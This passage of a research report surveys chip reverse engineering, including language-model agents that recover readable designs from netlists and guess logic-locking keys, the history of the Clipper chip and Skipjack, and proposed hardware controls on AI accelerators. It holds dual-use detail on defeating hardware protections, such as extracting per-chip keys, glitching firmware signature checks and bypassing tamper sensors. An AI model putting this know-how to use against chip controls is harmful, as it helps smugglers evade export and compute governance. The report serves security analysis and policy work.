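Researchers reading a modern chip follow much the same steps as Nohl's team, with different tools. They often start by cutting a cross-section of one copy to learn each layer's thickness and material. They then strip the layers from other copies with acids, plasma, ion beams or polishing. Software stitches together the pictures of each layer and aligns the layers. The next step, segmentation, marks every wire, transistor and vertical link so that a program can list the gates and their connections.

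Segmentation is difficult because chips look so different. A program trained on one chip often fails on the next, so researchers usually label some pictures of every new chip by hand. Dust can also hide a connection, and noise can make two neighbouring wires look joined.

Gehrmann and colleagues tried to remove that step. They took SAM2, Meta's general-purpose program for picking out objects in photographs, and trained it on images of 48 metal layers from up to 14 chips, with nodes from 200 nm down to 20 nm. Their training penalised broken and wrongly joined wires as well as wrong pixels, because a tiny gap changes the circuit and a ragged edge does not. They counted errors in the same way, including missed and invented wires:

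| Images tested | Best earlier method they could reproduce | SAMSEM |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the seven chips used for training | 4.44% | 0.72% |
| Seven chips not used for training | 22.25% | 5.53% |
| New images after training on all 14 chips | Not given | 0.62% |

Without this training, SAM2 had an error rate of 75.6 per cent.

Even the lowest of these error rates leaves mistakes for a person to correct. Nohl's team traced about 1,500 connections for the Mifare Classic's cipher and random number generator. If errors affected the same share of those connections, a rate of 0.72 per cent would mean about 11 mistakes and 5.53 per cent about 83. A single mistake can make a reconstructed cipher give wrong results. Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic and expect analysts to keep correcting the output by hand.

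Outsiders can rarely check such figures. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers, often because the images or other test data were missing. Gehrmann and colleagues published their trained models but withheld their images for legal reasons.

### From a netlist to a readable design

A netlist from a modern chip may list hundreds of thousands of unnamed gates. Software first looks for flip-flops that belong together, for example because they share control signals, as the bits of one stored number usually do. It then compares each group with known circuits such as counters and adders, and a mathematical solver can prove that a suspected match is correct. According to Karadağ and colleagues, researchers have done much less on the later steps of working out the whole algorithm and its purpose. Almost all the published methods also assume an error-free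 netlist, which imaging does not provide.

Language models can now do part of this work. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, describe a system called LOCA that turns a netlist into code an engineer can read. It works in three stages:

- A program divides the netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next contents of a group of related flip-flops.
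- Language-model agents rewrite the pieces in parallel. A solver either proves that a new version behaves exactly like the original gates or returns an example where it does not, and the agent can try again.
- More agents combine the pieces and remove repetition, with another proof after each change.

A copy of the gates would pass every proof, so Efe and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it also removed more than 60 per cent of the basic logic operations. They tested 21 combinations of a model and a circuit. LOCA succeeded at least once in 17 of them, compared with six when they gave a model the whole netlist at once. With the cheapest model, a run typically cost less than a dollar. The final version recovered circuits of up to 4,909 gates. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate part of an Intel processor in one of two runs.

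LOCA failed in all three attempts on a 3,375-gate circuit for the DES cipher. Its best version was correct but removed only 39 per cent of the operations. These failures would not protect a secret cipher much, because anyone with the netlist can already encrypt messages by simulating it. A readable version mainly helps people look for weaknesses. Efe and colleagues also started from perfect netlists produced by design software rather than from photographs, which is a more serious limitation.

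### Finding a cipher among 424,341 gates

Someone looking for a cipher does not need to understand the rest of the chip. Most ciphers store a block of bits in flip-flops, scramble it with a fixed circuit, put the result back in the same flip-flops and repeat. The wires leaving those flip-flops therefore lead mostly back to them.

Leander and colleagues built HAWKEYE to search for this pattern. It does not need a description of the specific cipher, so it could also find a secret one. In 44.3 seconds, it located all the major ciphers and related functions in Earl Grey, an open-source security chip with 424,341 gates. In smaller tests, it found the cipher in 17 of 18 designs for FPGAs and in all 18 for ordinary chips. It reported at most three false candidates in each of six circuits without cryptography. HAWKEYE was designed for block ciphers and similar algorithms, but it also found some random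 number generators based on linear feedback shift registers.

HAWKEYE needs the netlist of the area it searches, and Leander and colleagues again used error-free netlists. An analyst can reduce the imaging by looking at the gates before tracing any wires, as Nohl's team did. Design software tends to place connected gates close together, so a cipher usually forms a cluster. The analyst would then need to image the metal layers only in that part of the chip.

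Scattering the cipher's gates across the chip would remove this shortcut, and the analyst would have to image and trace wires over a much larger area. But it would not hide the cipher from a tool like HAWKEYE, which uses only the connections between gates, not their positions. This supports Nohl's view that scrambled placement might defeat a person but not a program, although Leander and colleagues did not test that directly.

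Rearranging the logic does not seem to help much either. Efe and colleagues changed the structure of three small circuits without changing their function, for instance by duplicating flip-flops or moving them to different points in the logic. LOCA still recovered the design in 35 of 39 runs.

### Look-alike gates and changes in doping

A stronger defence is to make different gates look the same. The designer can do this by varying the doping, the small amounts of other elements in the silicon that determine how a transistor behaves, without changing the shape of anything on the chip. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed that a malicious manufacturer could use doping to alter a chip invisibly. The same technique can hide a gate's function from a reverse engineer.

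In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal these differences after all. They made a chip with gates disguised by doping and removed its layers down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors. The microscope's beam charges the contacts, and the charge each one keeps depends on the doping beneath it, so some look brighter than others. This let the researchers distinguish all four possible combinations of doping. Engineers call the effect passive voltage contrast and normally use it to find manufacturing faults. IOActive (2025) used it to read stored bits from a type of memory that manufacturers had marketed as highly secure.

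The disguise still makes an attack more expensive. Sugawara and colleagues calculated that photographing the contact layer takes up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) calls the technique slow for chips with millions of transistors. Changes to the doping in the channel, the part of a transistor that switches on and off, may be harder to detect, because the method the paper describes for finding them is even more expensive.

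Some ordinary gates look alike even without disguise. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard cells in four chips by the positions of their vias, the vertical links to the wiring. In the 28 nm library, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns. Most of the closest matches were between gates with opposite outputs, such as XOR and XNOR, which gives 0 whenever XOR gives 1. Someone reading a cipher from such images could easily get some bits the wrong way round.

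To test how much confusion hidden functions cause, Efe and colleagues gave every type of gate in a 43-gate circuit a false label. After they ruled out some interpretations by simulation, 379 remained. The correct one gave the most compact design of the nine they tried, but only by a narrow margin. LOCA could not identify the correct interpretation because Efe and colleagues assumed an attacker without a working chip. That assumption fits a dishonest factory that receives the design before production, but someone who has bought a card or a car key can compare each interpretation with the real device.

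### Locked circuits

Logic locking adds extra inputs to a circuit, which then works properly only if the chip supplies the right key bits. For example, a designer can insert an XOR gate into a wire and connect the gate's second input to a key bit. The gate passes the signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the reverse. The designer can mix the two types and rearrange the surrounding logic so that the type of gate no longer reveals the correct bit.

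In eight attempts on locked circuits, Efe and colleagues recovered the locked version with its key inputs but never the original design. They then asked language models to guess the keys, which were 8 or 16 bits long:

| Protection | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Key gates, six locks on published circuits | GPT-6.1-sol | 69 of 120 |
| Key gates, the same six locks | Claude models | 6 of 150 |
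| Key gates, two unpublished circuits | GPT-6.1-sol | 27 of 80 |
| Secret sequence of inputs that unlocks the circuit | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 52 of 60 |

A 16-bit key has 65,536 possible values, so random guessing does not explain the GPT model's results. The results on unpublished circuits also suggest that the model did not rely only on memorized copies of the original designs. But an answer that a model gave repeatedly was not always correct. For one circuit, Claude Haiku gave the same wrong key ten times out of ten.

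An attacker needs a working chip to tell a right guess at the key from a wrong one. Anyone who buys the chip can find an input for which two possible keys give different results, run it on the chip and discard the key whose result doesn't match. Efe and colleagues mention existing attacks that query a working chip, but they did not run any, and none of their locked circuits was a cipher.

Locking brings a secret design closer to Kerckhoffs's principle, because the secret becomes a number instead of a whole circuit. But chips with identical locked circuits need the same key, so they have the same weakness as car keys and door locks that share a master key.

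### Checking a chip against its design

The same methods can protect a chip's buyer. Many companies design chips but pay another firm to make them, and that firm, or someone who intercepts the design files, could add a hidden function. To check for this, the company can photograph a finished chip and compare it with the design. This is easier than reverse engineering because the company already knows what every gate should be.

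In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether imaging could reveal differences between a chip and its design, using four chips made at different process nodes. One team could not alter the finished chips, so it made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design files, according to All About Circuits. The other team had to find the differences. To them, the chips appeared to contain cells that were missing from the design, or different cells from those the design listed. The 40 changes affected about 0.001 per cent of the 3.4 million cells.

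The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, which exposed the gates without removing the wiring above them. They photographed this one layer with an electron microscope. Their software searched for added cells by checking for vias where the design had only filler, and for replaced cells by comparing every cell with another of the same type.

| Node | Cells | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
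|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. Many of the false alarms came from dust and debris. A person can check a few hundred suspicious cells by eye, and the imaging times are also manageable for chips of one to two square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm test, however, imaging a processor of 100 square millimetres with one microscope would take about five months.

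All three missed changes were on the 28 nm chip. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find them. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images without machine learning. They averaged the via positions of up to 50 copies of each cell type to remove noise, then checked whether each cell on the chip fitted another type better than the one in the design. This method found every change on all four chips and reduced false alarms on three of them.

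Random changes are easier to find than ones a careful attacker would choose. Dorschel and colleagues therefore designed a backdoor using only cells that look alike. They replaced two cells in a 28 nm version of a small open-source processor, and three in a 65 nm version, with their opposites, without changing the wiring. The processor then gave every program full privileges, so any program could read protected memory. The researchers did not manufacture the altered processor, but the earlier images showed how nearly all its cells would look.

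Imaging that reveals doping might distinguish some of these cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. They suggest that designers of high-security chips identify the look-alike pairs in advance and avoid them. They expect this to add little to the chip's size and slow it only slightly. The check would still destroy every chip it examined, so a buyer would have to assume that the remaining chips match the samples.

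## The Clipper chip: a classified cipher in a government-access chip

On 16 April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, designed its cipher, Skipjack, and classified the details. Clipper is a rare example of governance hardware that relied on a secret design. The secrecy was meant to stop people from using the cipher without government access, rather than to hide a weakness in it.

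The plan grew out of a telephone accessory that AT&T announced in 1992. Blaze (2011), who worked for AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the device fitted between a phone and its handset and encrypted calls with the public cipher DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a system with government access. AT&T agreed to use that system in return for a government promise to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, and it recalled the DES version.

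### How the government could decrypt a call

Clipper used key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of a key and releases it only under agreed conditions. Each chip had its own permanent unit key, and two agencies each held one component of it. All compatible chips also shared a single family key. A call worked like this:

- The two phones agreed on a session key, a new key for that call.
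- The sending chip encrypted the session key with its unit key, added its serial number and a check value, and encrypted the result with the family key. This produced the law enforcement access field.
- The chip sent the field along with the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field.
- Investigators who had recorded the call used the family key to read the serial number, then asked the two agencies for that chip's components.
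- XORing the two components gave the unit key, which decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call.

Neither component was useful alone. For example, with four-bit numbers, if one agency holds 1010 and the other holds 0111, the unit key is 1101. Someone who sees only 1010 learns nothing about the unit key, because it could be any of the 16 possible keys, depending on the other component.

However, the unit key never changed. Once the agencies released it for one investigation, it could decrypt anything the chip had ever encrypted or ever would. The designers relied on official procedures to prevent this.

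### Why officials classified the cipher

The clearest explanation for the secrecy comes from five outside experts whom the government asked to examine the cipher. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) wrote that anyone who knew Skipjack could build devices that worked with genuine ones but did not implement the access field properly, giving users excellent encryption that investigators could not read. The experts also wrote that Skipjack used the same design techniques as ciphers that protected classified information, and that publishing the cipher could reveal them.

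The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) called a classified algorithm "essential to the effectiveness of the key escrow solution" because classification prevented anyone from making devices that used the cipher without the escrow.

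NXP had kept Crypto1 secret from people who might attack its customers. The government kept Clipper's cipher secret from the chip's customers as well, and from manufacturers who might sell them a version without the access field. The encryption was supposed to stay secure even if the design became public, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but enforcing government access depended on keeping the design secret.

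Keeping Skipjack secret could at best stop people from using it without escrow, but they could still use another cipher. The government therefore had to make Skipjack attractive, and it offered a stronger cipher than DES in products that companies could export. Companies needed a licence to export any encryption product, and the government made clear that it would not grant one for encryption it could not break.

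### What the 1993 review concluded

NIST invited 11 experts to review Skipjack, and six declined. The other five first met in June 1993 at a research centre that worked for the NSA, heard a full description from the cipher's designer, and reported on 28 July.

They first considered an attacker who knows the cipher and tries every key. Skipjack's key has 80 bits, and each encryption takes 32 steps. The reviewers imagined a machine with 1.2 billion chips at a dollar each, every one of them performing a billion steps per second:

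- 2^80 keys × 32 steps ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 steps
- 1.2 billion chips × 1 billion steps per second = 1.2 × 10^18 steps per second
- 3.9 × 10^25 ÷ 1.2 × 10^18 ≈ 32 million seconds, or about a year

They also compared Skipjack with DES, whose key is 24 bits shorter. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before breaking Skipjack became as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993.

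To judge whether any attack was faster than trying every key, the reviewers relied heavily on the NSA's own work. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of effort, so they mainly examined how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some tests of their own, such as checking whether the output looked random and whether certain keys were weak, and found no problems.

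Brickell and colleagues concluded that Skipjack's strength against attack did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret, but that its structure had to stay classified to protect law enforcement and national security.

Outsiders had reason to be cautious about the reviewers' conclusion. The reviewers ran their randomness tests on an NSA computer with help from NSA staff, and one reviewer was working on AT&T's Clipper phone at the time. Nobody else could repeat their analysis while the cipher was secret, but their conclusion was specific enough to check once the cipher became public five years later.

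### Hiding the cipher in the chip

NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) required chips to be "highly resistant to reverse engineering", whether or not the attacker destroyed the chip. The American company Mykotronx designed the Clipper chip, and VLSI Technology manufactured it.

According to *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996), the Clipper chip was protected mainly by leaving its secret cipher incomplete until after manufacture. The mask, the pattern from which a factory makes a chip, was unclassified. A later step fused tiny links on each chip, which completed the cipher and stored the device's key. The links were made of amorphous silicon, which made them harder to see under a microscope. Photographing the gates and wires, as Nohl's team did with the Mifare Classic, would therefore not have been enough to reconstruct Skipjack.

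Anderson and Kuhn thought the protection would fail given enough effort, because published electron microscope pictures of the link technology suggested that an analyst could recover the secret by cutting through the chip and examining the cross-section. They also wrote that they were "reliably informed" that at least one American chipmaker had reverse-engineered Clipper shortly after its launch. They did not name the company or their informant, and no chipmaker seems to have published such results.

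The government did not expect the protection to last indefinitely. NIST estimated that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat it on one version of the chip. That cost is at least a thousand times what Nohl's team spent on equipment for the Mifare Classic, but one to four years is a short time for a telephone standard. Replacing the chip after a disclosure would not have restored the secret, because new phones would still have needed Skipjack to talk to old ones.

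Skipjack stayed unpublished for just over five years, longer than NIST's estimate. This is weak evidence of how well the links worked, because few people had Clipper phones, and someone who wanted encryption without government access could use a public cipher instead of spending millions to obtain this one. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* includes a photograph of an opened chip that Travis Goodspeed published in April 2009, almost 11 years after the cipher became public. No public recovery of Skipjack by imaging is known, so Clipper cannot show how long such a secret would survive in a popular product.

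### Objections and few buyers

NIST asked for comments before adopting the standard and received them from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed it:

| Objection | Industry organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the escrow system not announced | 19 | 213 |
| Secret algorithm | 15 | 193 |
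| Possible infringement of individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| Harm to American competitiveness | 8 | 28 |
| No guarantee against a later ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| Software would be more useful and cheaper | 4 | 7 |
| Cost of the escrow database and equipment | 2 | 9 |

The individuals were not a representative sample, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals, and most repeated its arguments. The industry column is probably more informative. Two thirds of the industry organisations objected to the secret algorithm, far more than objected to the cost.

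In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could make the access field useless to investigators while keeping Skipjack's full protection. He did this without learning the classified cipher. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that government researchers had known and accepted this possibility, and that anyone who wanted to avoid government access would more likely choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. This defence was reasonable, but it also meant that classifying Skipjack had protected the access rule only against people who were unlikely to try hard to avoid it.

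According to Blaze, AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system, and its phone devices cost more than $1,000 each. Crypto Museum describes the chip as defunct by 1996. NIST did not formally withdraw the standard until October 2015.

### Declassification in 1998

The NSA also used Skipjack in Fortezza, a plug-in card that secured email in the Defense Message System, the American military's messaging network. Each user's computer needed a card reader, and Nextgov's *NSA to declassify two security algorithms* (1998) reported that the Department of Defense found it too expensive to equip everyone. The department wanted software that would run on existing computers, but anyone who could disassemble a program containing Skipjack could have recovered the cipher. *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (1998) described declassifying the algorithms as the only way the NSA could get Fortezza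 in software.

The Department of Defense announced the declassification on 23 June 1998. Its *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) explained that industry could now develop products that worked with Fortezza. Four years earlier, officials had called secrecy essential because it prevented other companies from making compatible devices without escrow. With Clipper abandoned, the department no longer had an access rule to protect and wanted more compatible products.

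### Breaking 31 of 32 rounds

NIST published the cipher on 24 June. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) report in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* that they had written up their first observations by the next day, after several hours of work.

Their best attack reached 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, the steps that the reviewers had counted. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, based it on something that the cipher can never do. Skipjack encrypts 64 bits at a time, as four 16-bit words. The researchers compared two messages that differ only in the second word, and asked whether the results could differ only in the first word after 24 rounds:

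| Stage | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| After 12 rounds, working forwards from the start | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| After 12 rounds, working backwards from the end | Different | Different | Same | Different |
| End, after 24 rounds | Different | Same | Same | Same |

The two middle rows describe the same point in the encryption but contradict each other on words 3 and 4, so no key can turn this start into this end. An attacker can use this to rule out keys by encrypting many pairs of messages, guessing the key bits used in the rounds outside these 24, and undoing those rounds. Any guess that leads to the impossible pattern must be wrong.

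The attack on 31 rounds takes about 2^78 steps, compared with 2^80 possible keys. It also needs at least 17 billion message blocks chosen by the attacker and about 2.3 million terabytes of memory, so it was never a practical threat. It does not extend directly to all 32 rounds.

The margin was still thin, as Biham and colleagues also found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations made all 32 rounds breakable on a PC in seconds. But the NSA's unmodified cipher held up against this work, as the 1993 reviewers had predicted. The reviewers' other worry, that publication would reveal classified design techniques, is harder to assess from outside. Publication had one clear public benefit, because the researchers used the same kind of attack to improve the best known results against two other ciphers, IDEA and Khufu.

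### Why Clipper failed

Clipper would probably have failed because of its access policy even if its cipher, Skipjack, had been public. The government would still have held a growing database of keys, which Blaze considers a very attractive target for eavesdroppers, and criminals would still have had no reason to buy a phone that the police could tap. Blaze also reports that officials tried to revive escrow in new forms, later under the name "key recovery", and had given up by the end of the decade, when they relaxed the export rules. If the secret cipher had been the main obstacle, one of these later attempts should have had a better chance.

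Judging by the industry comments, distrust of the secret design also damaged the programme, but how much is hard to measure. The government declassified Skipjack only after the programme had collapsed, so nobody found out whether publishing it in 1993 would have won more users. NVIDIA sells AI chips, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites Clipper's flaws and the loss of user confidence as arguments against building controls into such chips.

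The cost came partly from the secrecy. *Clipper Chip Technology*, a summary from April 1993, gives a price of $26 for a programmed chip, a small part of the price of a $1,000 phone device. On a computer, however, software could encrypt at almost no extra cost, but a classified cipher could not be used in software. The Fortezza cards are the best evidence that the added cost mattered, because the Department of Defense had no reason to distrust an NSA cipher and still found the hardware too expensive.

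Even if Skipjack had been published, a software version of Clipper would not have been easy to make. NIST pointed out that software is easy to change, which made it difficult to devise a secure software version of the escrow. A user could have removed the access field. Publication would have ended the need to hide the cipher, but the chip would still have been needed to stop its owner from altering the access mechanism.

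There may also have been few customers for a $1,000 telephone scrambler of any kind. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* lists five versions of AT&T's device, two of which had no Clipper chip and used AT&T's own weaker ciphers. AT&T eventually cancelled the whole product and sold the division that made it.

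## What AI-chip controls would have to keep secret

More than thirty years after Clipper, lawmakers and researchers are again proposing governance hardware, this time for AI accelerators, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. Some proposals would help the United States find out whether smugglers have taken exported chips to China. Others would let a company or a country prove how it uses its chips. In both cases the chip's holder may want to defeat the control, and a government trying to do so could spend far more than the researchers who recovered ciphers from cards and car keys did.

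### Four kinds of control

- Location verification: the chip proves roughly where it is.
- Usage reporting: the chip, or software running beside it, keeps records of its work that an auditor can check.
- Expiring licences: the chip stops working unless its holder regularly obtains a new authorisation.
- Limits on linking: the chip exchanges data only with approved chips, so its holder cannot add it to a larger cluster.

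Location verification can rely on timing. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs with its own secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 6 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,800 kilometres, so the chip is within 900 kilometres. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away, but never closer. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that such a check has already been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 accelerators.

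*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a usage-reporting system that copies the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of each copy. The developer later gives an auditor the full copies, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed between copies. A copy the developer had altered would no longer match its hash.

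Petrie and Aarne think new firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip, could give existing accelerators an expiring licence, so that they would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. To limit linking, chips would encrypt the data they exchange, and only approved chips would receive the keys. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing both measures in parallel with a more ambitious design called flexHEG.

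Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part report. FlexHEG would add a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure to protect the hardware from tampering. The full system is still a concept. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimate that a version built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts on it to displace older chips in the most advanced AI work.

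### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

Only location verification is close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031.

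Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the final package. The Act was not yet law at that point.

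Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered in the House in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism would not have to be in the chip and could be a regular on-site inspection, a trusted company's confirmation that it still has all its chips, or a location check through a trusted server. The amendment does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to require kill switches. It also leaves out chips inside the United States. The department would consider stronger mechanisms within two years and could require them up to two years after that.

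In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator.

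On 30 November Nvidia announced its own requirement that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026; TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). Nvidia had earlier argued against building backdoors and kill switches into chips. The new requirement doesn't contradict that position, because software that reports a location is not a kill switch. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling.

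### How open the proposals are

Huizenga's amendment does not settle whether a mechanism's design should be public. It requires the Commerce Department to consult the public, universities and security experts, but it allows classified annexes to the department's reports. The later reports must be based on an assessment that includes an estimate of the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. That estimate would interest smugglers, so it would presumably go in a classified annex.

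Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source, so that anyone can check it for backdoors. Because it would be small and separate from the accelerator, a manufacturer could publish its design without giving away trade secrets. They are less optimistic about the enclosure. Only four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Little is publicly known about how these devices resist tampering, which Petrie and Aarne attribute to the hardware industry's reliance on obscurity.

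### What images would reveal

A control on an AI chip has several parts, and secrecy matters more for some than for others:

| Part | Would images reveal it? | Would the control survive disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm built into gates | Yes, in principle | Yes, if its security depends only on keys |
| Per-chip key | Not from pictures of the gates, but probing might | Yes, on every other chip |
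| Firmware | Usually not, but there are other ways to copy it | Yes, unless having a copy is enough to unlock a chip |
| Tamper sensors | Mostly | Partly |
| Detection thresholds | Only if they are fixed in the circuit | Depends on the rule |

The algorithm is the easiest part of a control to publish. Nobody has publicly recovered a circuit from chips as advanced as current accelerators, but a designer should assume that a government could. A licence check can withstand this if it uses public-key signatures, which are created with a secret key and verified with a different, public key. The chip needs only the public key, so even a perfect set of images would not let an attacker forge a licence. The Mifare Classic lacked this protection because its cards and readers had to share a secret.

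The secret signing key stays with whoever issues the licences. Anyone who stole it could license every chip, so it needs better protection than any single chip. For updates to flexHEG's rules, Petrie and Aarne propose requiring approval from several parties named in advance. If each party held its own key, a thief could not approve an update by stealing just one.

A chip needs its own secret key to sign usage reports and responses to location checks. An attacker who extracted the key could use a cheap computer near the location-checking server to impersonate an accelerator thousands of kilometres away. Petrie and Aarne suggest generating the key with a physically unclonable function, or PUF, a circuit that measures tiny manufacturing differences unique to each chip. The key then exists only while the chip is using it, so scanning the chip at other times would not reveal it. But the key passes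 through wires and registers, where an attacker might read it with a fine probe or a laser. The damage would be mostly limited to that chip, and the issuer could stop accepting its signatures.

Firmware is the same on every chip of a given model, and researchers have copied similar programs out of car immobilisers and a door lock. Leaked firmware should do little harm if the chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, since reading a program does not let anyone sign a changed version. But Petrie and Aarne describe how disturbing the power supply at the exact moment of the signature check can make a false signature pass, and having the program could help an attacker time this. Repeating the check makes the attack harder.

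Petrie and Aarne also warn about a design that would rely on keeping the firmware secret. The accelerator would store the firmware encrypted, and opening the enclosure would destroy the PUF key needed to decrypt it. But an attacker with one unencrypted copy could unlock every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak one. The system would still depend on a secret design even though each device had a unique key.

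The case for secrecy is strongest for tamper sensors. These include wire meshes, which some chips already have, and detectors for heat, radiation and laser light. A sensor that detects tampering could trigger capacitors that destroy the chip with a voltage surge, or ignite a fast-burning material on its surface. Someone who opens a few chips can locate most of the sensors and plan a way round them, but must still do the delicate work of bypassing them on every chip.

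A designer can also make part of each enclosure unique. For instance, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing cooling air through metal foam and using radio signals to check the foam's exact shape. An attacker who read the published method would still not know the shape of the foam in a particular unit.

Detection thresholds determine what counts as a violation, such as how many location checks a chip can miss before someone investigates. The holder needs to know a legal limit to obey it. But the signs that inspectors use to recognise a disguised violation would have to stay secret, because a cheat who knew them could stay just below the threshold. Storing these signs on the inspectors' own computers would protect them from imaging, but the holder could still learn them by testing what triggers an alarm, a form of black-box analysis.

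Random checks reduce the need for hidden thresholds. Suppose inspectors announce that they will examine 5 per cent of a company's chips, chosen at random on the day. If the company has tampered with 100 chips, the chance that the inspectors miss all of them is about 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. The rule can be public, and only the selection has to stay secret until the inspectors arrive. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, criticises the committee's version of the Act for mentioning only "periodic" inspections, which might give a company time to move its chips before the inspectors come.

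### Paying once or paying for every chip

A calculation shows why keys matter more than the design. Suppose a secret design costs *C* to recover and is the same for all *N* chips, but each chip also has its own key, which costs *k* to extract. For illustration, assume that *C* is $10 million, *N* is 100,000 and *k* is $5,000; these figures are invented.

- Secret design only: *C* ÷ *N* = $10 million ÷ 100,000 = $100 per chip
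- Separate keys only: *k* = $5,000 per chip, or $500 million for all of them
- Both: $100 + $5,000 = $5,100 per chip

With these numbers, hiding the design adds 2 per cent to the attacker's costs. If the manufacturer used the same key in every chip, the attacker would also pay the $5,000 only once, or 5 cents per chip.

Secrecy matters more against a small smuggler. The two costs are equal at *C* ÷ *k* = 2,000 chips. A smuggler with only 200 chips would have to spend $50,000 per chip to recover the design alone, but could wait for someone else to do the work and sell the result, as Scorpio did with Tango Programmer for €1,000.

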